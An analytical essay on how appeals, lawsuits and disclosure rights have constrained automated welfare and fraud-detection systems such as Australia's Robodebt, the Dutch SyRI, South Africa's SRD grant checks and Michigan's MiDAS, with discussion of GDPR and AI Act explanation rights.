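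Rotterdam, Amsterdam and the Australian government all estimated the savings before their systems went into full use, which put part of each system's objective into numbers. Publishing these estimates would be useful to outsiders if the assumptions behind them were included, but none of the four kinds of disclosure reliably makes them public. The Canadian register has no separate field for expected savings, and BOSCO's code gives Civio no access to the government's planning. The Robodebt papers became public through a royal commission that could compel the government to hand them over.

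A budget paper can also conceal the method, as Robodebt's Cabinet proposal did. A reader would have needed both the proposal and the averaging rule to learn what officials wanted and how they planned to get it.

Agencies would find it harder to justify withholding a cost estimate than a list of risk indicators, because knowing the total an agency hopes to recover doesn't help a fraudster avoid a check. The estimate can also reveal harm that the agency has not counted. If the invented agency published a plan to run 2,000 checks and find 580 overpayments, a reader could work out that it expected to investigate 1,420 households that owed nothing, even if its officials never mentioned false flags.

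## What appeals and lawsuits can change

Someone who has worked out an agency's objective from its code and budget papers still needs a way to make the agency respond. An individual appeal is usually cheap to start but corrects only one result. A court challenge to the underlying method or law can stop a calculation that an agency has used on hundreds of thousands of people, but it takes lawyers, money and often years.

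### Why an agency can lose appeals and carry on

Terry Carney ruled against debts based on averaged income as a tribunal member in 2017. In *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* (2026), he reports that Robodebt raised 794,000 false debts against 526,000 people, and that only about one debt in 2,000, or roughly 400, reached the tribunal. The tribunal ruled against the scheme in about 210 decisions, and the government did not appeal any of them.

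The agency may have had a financial reason not to appeal its losses. The debts came to about A$1.75 billion, or an average of A$2,200 each. If the people who won owed the average amount, giving up all 210 of those debts cost less than half a million dollars, whereas accepting the tribunal's reasoning for everyone would have cost the full A$1.75 billion. Hearings and rulings at the tribunal's next level were public, so an appeal there would have put that sum at risk.

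Most people never reached the tribunal. They first had to go through two internal reviews, one of which the law did not require. The department also delayed making the final decision that a person needed before going to the tribunal, so some people kept arguing with the same officials or gave up. It had not marked Robodebt cases in its records either, so to count them for the Royal Commission, staff had to read through debt files looking for suspiciously steady earnings.

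An agency can obey a ruling in the case at hand and ignore it in all the others, which American lawyers call "non-acquiescence". It can get the same result by settling, or by recalculating a debt as zero before a judge rules, as the Australian government did with Madeleine Masterton's, and the claimant has little reason to refuse.

### SyRI and the secret risk model

The Dutch system SyRI combined personal data from several authorities to find people who might be committing benefit or tax fraud. A municipality and other agencies could jointly ask the ministry of social affairs to run it on a neighbourhood. The law let them link 17 categories of data, including work, fines, property, debts and health insurance. Software compared the linked records with a risk model. The ministry then reported the people it considered worth investigating, and nobody had to tell them they had been reported.

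Several human rights and privacy groups and the trade union FNV sued the state in The Hague, arguing that the law behind SyRI violated the right to private life in Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights. Dutch courts can set aside an act of parliament that conflicts with a binding treaty, though they may not test one against the Dutch constitution. The groups did not ask the court to correct anyone's result, which would have been difficult because people did not know whether they had one.

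The judges had little evidence about the software. The state refused to disclose the risk model or its indicators, arguing that people could then adapt their behaviour. The two sides disagreed about whether SyRI could learn from data, and the court could not determine who was right.

On 5 February 2020, the District Court of The Hague held that the provisions behind SyRI had no binding effect. The court accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim and that the state could use new technology to pursue it. But it found that the law did not strike a fair balance between that aim and the intrusion into people's lives, because nobody outside the government could check how SyRI worked. Without access to the model, the judges could not verify that the indicators were relevant, or rule out that the system singled people out for being poor or having a migration background.

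The government did not appeal and stopped using SyRI, but it still wanted to find fraud by linking data. Later in 2020 the lower house passed a bill, which critics named "Super SyRI", to let authorities, and in some cases companies, share data in partnerships against crime and fraud.

Under the court's reasoning, a state that published its risk model, told people about the reports on them and let someone check for bias could perhaps run a similar system lawfully. Adamantia Rachovitsa and Niclas Johann, whose analysis of the case Carney cites, argue that human rights and data protection law deal poorly with bias against a group as opposed to an individual. In a later case, a court might still use the balancing test to review the system's objective. The judges in 2020 did not have figures on how many innocent households the system flagged for each fraud it found. A court that had them would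 have to ask whether catching the fraud justified flagging those households.

### South Africa's relief grant

South Africa introduced the Social Relief of Distress grant in May 2020 for working-age adults without an income. It started at R350 a month and now pays R370, roughly half the food poverty line. *Governments shouldn't rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026), a Wits University explainer by the legal scholar Mark Gaffley, describes it as the country's first large-scale, fully digital grant. The social security agency's software searches tax, unemployment insurance and student aid records for signs of income and checks with banks how much money the applicant has received.

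In April 2022 the government made online applications compulsory, cut the income limit from R595 to R350 a month, and used the bank's figure whenever it conflicted with the databases. Within a month, applications fell from 15.8 million to 8.1 million and approvals from 10.9 million to 5.6 million. The Black Sash, a civil society organisation, sued over the changes. The government settled, and this time the court made the settlement an order, which raised the limit to R624 for everyone but left the automated checks in place.

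In 2023 the Institute for Economic Justice, a think tank, and the campaign group #PayTheGrants brought a broader case, both on their own behalf and in the public interest. They challenged the online-only procedure, the database and bank checks, the definition of income, the ban on new evidence in appeals, and the size of the grant.

The groups had evidence that the checks rejected people who qualified. In sworn statements, beneficiaries described how outdated records or a single deposit had excluded them, and the groups told the court that the government had not answered these statements. A university research unit had estimated in 2021 that old employment data led the system to reject 4.5 million of 13 million eligible people, about 35%. On appeal, the groups put the database error rate at 33% and said that 99% of individual appeals failed (Roberts, 2026, *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme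 Court of Appeal*). Appeals are likely to fail when applicants are not allowed to submit documents that the agency did not have the first time.

#### How the court defined income

The regulations excluded anyone who received "income or financial support" above the limit, but did not define either term. The government counted all money that entered an applicant's account. Judge Twala (2025), in *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development*, held that income meant money a person regularly received from work or investments, and that financial support meant regular support from the state or from someone with a duty to provide it.

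| Invented applicant | Government's reading | High Court's reading |
|---|---|---|
| Receives R700 once, to pass on to a grandmother | Over the limit | Qualifies |
| Receives R700 in most months from a friend with no duty to help | Over the limit | Qualifies |
| Earns R900 every month from odd jobs | Over the limit | Over the limit |
| Earns R500 every month from odd jobs | Qualifies | Qualifies |

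A bank check can show that R700 arrived in an account, but not why. As with income averaging, the software substituted an easily obtained figure for the one the law required. Twala still let the agency ask applicants about gifts and donations, as long as it then excluded any that were not income or support.

#### What the budget could justify

The government estimated that as many as 18.3 million people were eligible. At R370 a month, paying all of them would cost about R81 billion a year. The budget for 2024–25 was R33.6 billion, which the groups said would cover only 8 million people. Even if its checks had been perfectly accurate, the agency would not have had enough money to pay everyone who was eligible.

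The regulations allowed payments to stop once the money had run out. The Treasury pointed out that this had never happened. The groups said this was because the checks and the online form had kept the number of recipients within the budget, and they alleged that the social development department had openly admitted that this was the aim. The Treasury denied it and said the procedure was meant to prevent fraud and exclude people who did not qualify. It also warned that not counting loans and gifts as income would cost up to R60 billion a year.

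Twala agreed with the government that public money needs safeguards against abuse, waste and payments to people who do not qualify. But he held that officials could not design those safeguards to save money by turning away eligible people, and he found that the government's definition of income was intended to do that. The constitution requires the state to extend social assistance gradually, "within its available resources", so the government may argue openly about what it can afford, but on Twala's reasoning it may not use the vetting to reduce spending on people who qualify.

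A court judged a system's objective more directly in this case than in the other two. The finding may be vulnerable on appeal because Twala sometimes infers a rule's purpose from its effect without much explanation. An online form can exclude people without phones even if its designers only wanted to stop fraud.

#### The order and the appeal

The court declared the rules authorising bank and database checks invalid, according to Wits University. It also ordered the government to let rejected applicants submit new evidence and to deal with late and missing payments (Fasken, *Breaking barriers high court declares SRD grant rules unconstitutional*, 2025). The government had to accept applications in person, raise the grant gradually, and raise the income limit in line with the cost of living.

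Twala gave the government permission to appeal two months later, as Damons reported in *Treasury and SASSA granted leave to appeal ruling on SRD grant* (2025). The Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case on 25 August 2026. Damons (2026) reports in *South Africa* that the Treasury now puts the cost of the High Court's orders at up to R139 billion a year, and that the judges questioned whether people too poor to buy a phone should have to apply online.

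The court had still not ruled by 25 November, according to *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant* (Damons, 2026). About 8 million people were receiving the grant, as the budget had assumed. The government has extended the grant to March 2028 and prepared a permanent income support policy to replace it, but the Treasury insisted that the department wait for the judgment before seeking further approval. So far, the case has delayed a policy that might help the people it was brought for. The department still hopes to take the policy to Cabinet by the end of March 2027.

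### Michigan's automatic fraud findings

Michigan's unemployment agency introduced a system called MiDAS in 2013. Over two years, MiDAS accused more than 40,000 people of fraud without any human involvement, as Gilman recounts in *Code and Consequences* (2026). The agency demanded the money back with a 400% penalty, so an alleged overpayment of $2,000 became a bill for $10,000. More than a thousand of the accused declared bankruptcy.

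In *Cahoo v SAS Analytics* (2019), a federal appeals court described a MiDAS rule that spread a person's earnings evenly over a three-month quarter, much as Robodebt spread them over a year. If someone earned $6,500 in the first half of a quarter and then lost the job, the system would assume they earned $500 in each of the 13 weeks and treat a truthful report of no earnings in the weeks after the job ended as fraud. The agency sent a questionnaire, often to an online account the person no longer used, and treated a lack of reply as confirmation. Gilman adds that the notices were designed to make people admit to fraud unintentionally, and that MiDAS did not distinguish fraud from innocent mistakes.

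Gilman reports that 93% of the accusations were wrong, a figure from an early review of about 22,000 cases. A larger state review, finished in 2017, found that 85% of about 40,000 fully automated findings were wrong, as were 44% of about 22,600 findings in which staff had played some part. Human involvement seems to have reduced errors a good deal, although the two groups of cases may have differed. Even so, being wrong in almost half of fraud accusations is indefensible.

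The penalties went into a state fund, which grew from about $3 million to more than $60 million, so the agency had a financial interest in finding fraud. If a falsely accused person paid, the state collected five times the alleged overpayment.

The main state lawsuit, *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency*, was a class action by people whose tax refunds or wages the agency had seized. They claimed the agency had violated the state constitution by taking their property without proper notice or a chance to be heard. The appeals concerned points of law, and the judges took the plaintiffs' account as true for that purpose, so nobody had to prove at trial how the software worked.

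The agency argued that the plaintiffs had sued too late. In 2019 the Michigan Supreme Court held that the deadline ran from the day the agency took someone's money, not from the day it sent a notice the person might never have seen. In 2022 the court held, 4–3, that people could claim damages from the state for this kind of constitutional violation. That October, the state agreed to pay $20 million. That would be $500 for each of the 40,000 people accused, but only those from whom the agency had taken money could claim.

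By then the lawsuit had little left to change in the system. The agency had stopped issuing fraud findings by computer alone in 2015, while another group of claimants was suing it in federal court, and the legislature later reduced the penalties. The Supreme Court's rulings were about fair procedure and compensation. Michigan could have sent clear notices and held prompt hearings while keeping the fourfold penalty and the fund that benefited from it.

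### What European law lets a person find out

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. But a government can authorise such decisions through a law that includes suitable safeguards. If the automated decision is based on consent or a contract, the person can demand that a human intervene and can contest the decision.

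An agency might try to avoid Article 22 by having an employee approve every result. The EU's Court of Justice restricted this in the SCHUFA case in December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculated a score, and a bank used it to refuse a loan. The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. CNAF, the French family benefits agency, claims that its risk score is not a decision. After SCHUFA, that claim depends heavily on how often staff depart from the score. A claimant would still have to show that being selected for a check is comparable to being refused a loan. A home visit and a suspended payment might well be comparable, but a routine request for a payslip might not.

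People subject to automated decisions can also ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court of Justice explained what this means in February 2025, in a case about an Austrian customer. A mobile phone company had refused her a contract costing €10 a month, relying on a credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Explaining how different data would have changed the result might be enough, but a complicated formula would not. If a company claims that a trade secret prevents it from explaining, it has to show the information to a regulator or court, which then weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the person's right to an explanation.

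Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to an explanation from an organisation that uses a high-risk AI system in making a decision about them. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person believes have harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must explain the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. Unlike the GDPR's right to an explanation, this right also covers decisions that are not fully automated. Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right.

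#### Whether the delay affects Article 86

The EU's amendment was designed to postpone the sections of the AI Act that define and regulate high-risk systems, until December 2027 for benefits systems. Article 86, which contains the right to an explanation, is in a separate chapter on enforcement and remedies, which was due to apply from 2 August 2026. On that reading, the right has formally taken effect.

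The right may have little practical effect yet, because it covers only high-risk systems and an agency could argue that no system legally counts as high-risk until the classification rules apply. No court has settled this. Older systems pose a further problem, because the Act as adopted gave public authorities until August 2030 to bring systems already in use into compliance. For now, a benefits claimant would be safer relying on the GDPR.

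### Whether an explanation includes the objective

CNAF could tell the hypothetical single mother in the French example that the score predicts overpayments of at least €600, list the changes in her life that raised her score and explain how much each one added. This would probably satisfy the Court of Justice's standard, and she could use the explanation to correct a wrong date or an income she never had.

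If the agency were reasonably open, its explanation would include the target variable, because the score makes no sense without it. She could also ask under the GDPR for the purpose of the data processing, and the agency might answer that it wanted to pay people correctly. Neither right clearly obliges the agency to explain why the model ignores underpayments or why the minimum is €600, because the rights concern how the policy was applied to her, not the reasons for it.

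A broad reading of "meaningful information" might also require the agency to disclose what it was trying to achieve, because a person can hardly judge whether a score was a fair reason to investigate her without knowing that. But even then, the right to an explanation would let her learn the agency's reasons without letting her make it adopt better ones.

South African constitutional law comes closer to requiring reasons for the objective. Twala quotes *Mazibuko*, an earlier Constitutional Court judgment on access to water. Under that judgment, when someone challenges a social policy, the government must disclose what research it did, which alternatives it considered and why it chose its policy. It does not have to show that the policy was the best available. The duty to disclose applies to the policy and not to a single decision, so the government can't meet it by listing the factors in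 one person's score.

### Carney's test of the Australian reforms

Carney tests Australia's reforms by imagining another Robodebt with the same crude calculation and savings target, but entirely lawful, so nobody could have the Federal Court declare it illegal. He doubts that the old system of review would have stopped it without a change of government.

The Administrative Review Tribunal, which replaced the old tribunal in 2024, can publish decisions that Robodebt's officials would have preferred to keep private. Its president can refer a recurring problem to ministers, department heads and the Administrative Review Council, an advisory body. If a problem is referred to the council, the department has three months to report what it has done about it, but nobody can make the department fix it. The first referral concerned computers that had allocated earnings to the wrong payment fortnights,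 causing at least 100,000 incorrect payments. The council declined to hold an inquiry into the problem.

These powers also depend on somebody appealing. From April 2022 another Australian system cancelled unemployment payments automatically, although parliament had changed the law to make cancellation discretionary, and the tribunal did not detect the problem. Carney also points to the speed of automation. Robodebt raised as many debts in a week as staff had raised by hand in a year. Even a fast tribunal would see only a small sample of cases, long after the letters had gone out.

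Carney would widen the definition of a reviewable decision to include, for example, the algorithm that assigns unemployed people to different levels of support. He would not extend individual appeals to software that selects people for fraud investigations, arguing that it does no more harm than a human investigator choosing cases. He does want a regulator to examine this software for bias. His argument against appeals is less convincing for the French and Dutch systems, where a check could mean an unannounced home visit or a delayed benefit. A human investigator's choice can cause the same harm, which is a reason to make both reviewable.

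His larger proposal is a regulator with enforcement powers that looks for harm without waiting for complaints. It would consider the total harm and how people on benefits experience it, since an error of a few dollars a fortnight can look low-risk even when it affects 100,000 people. It could also count false flags and unnecessary investigations, which most of the audits described earlier did not do.

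Carney is sceptical that a government would let anyone examine a large savings measure before announcing it. He cites the political scientist Jacob Priergaard, who traces Robodebt partly to the structure of the budget. Human Services did not set policy, so when ministers demanded savings, it could offer little except cheaper administration and more compliance checks. The Royal Commission's reforms left that structure in place. Carney suggests that governments at least introduce large savings measures as trials, change them in response to users, and have the finance department accept beforehand that the savings may shrink. These steps would make a scheme like Robodebt easier to stop.

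### Suing on behalf of everyone affected

An agency can afford to give up 210 debts, but in a class action it can't protect the rest by settling with one claimant, because the case already includes the others. Robodebt's class action contributed to the decision to refund everyone, and the Federal Court approved the second settlement in June 2026. But class actions mostly seek money after the harm is done, and a government can pay, admit nothing and design another scheme. Gilman makes a similar point about American benefits hearings, where people may win years later but still have a fraud accusation on record.

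Organisations can sometimes sue before any individual knows they have been harmed. In The Hague, this allowed a challenge to SyRI even though people could not find out whether it had flagged them. In South Africa, it let two groups challenge the form, the databases and the budget in one case, whereas each rejected applicant could have contested only one bank statement. The GDPR allows but does not require EU countries to let non-profit groups bring data protection cases without a mandate from a particular person. Governments object that such groups may pursue their own priorities and that courts would have to hear political disputes. A court can limit these risks by requiring a group to have a record of work on the issue and a concrete rule to challenge. Groups also need money, and Carney notes that Australian law does not prevent a future government from again barring legal aid bodies from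 public interest cases.

The easiest reform may be to require agencies to apply a ruling to everyone in the same position. Because a single tribunal member may be wrong, or may have decided on unusual facts, an agency could instead be allowed to appeal publicly within a fixed period. Human Services would have had to choose between appealing and changing its practice in March 2017, after Carney's ruling, two and a half years before it stopped raising debts from averages alone.

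Australian officials came close to this after the tribunal's 2024 ruling on misallocated earnings, when they suspended recovery of the affected debts without waiting for each person to appeal. Parliament then changed the law retrospectively and set up a compensation scheme, which Carney calls arbitrary. A duty to apply rulings would not have prevented the retrospective change, because courts apply whatever objective the law contains and parliament can change the law, though it has to do so in public.
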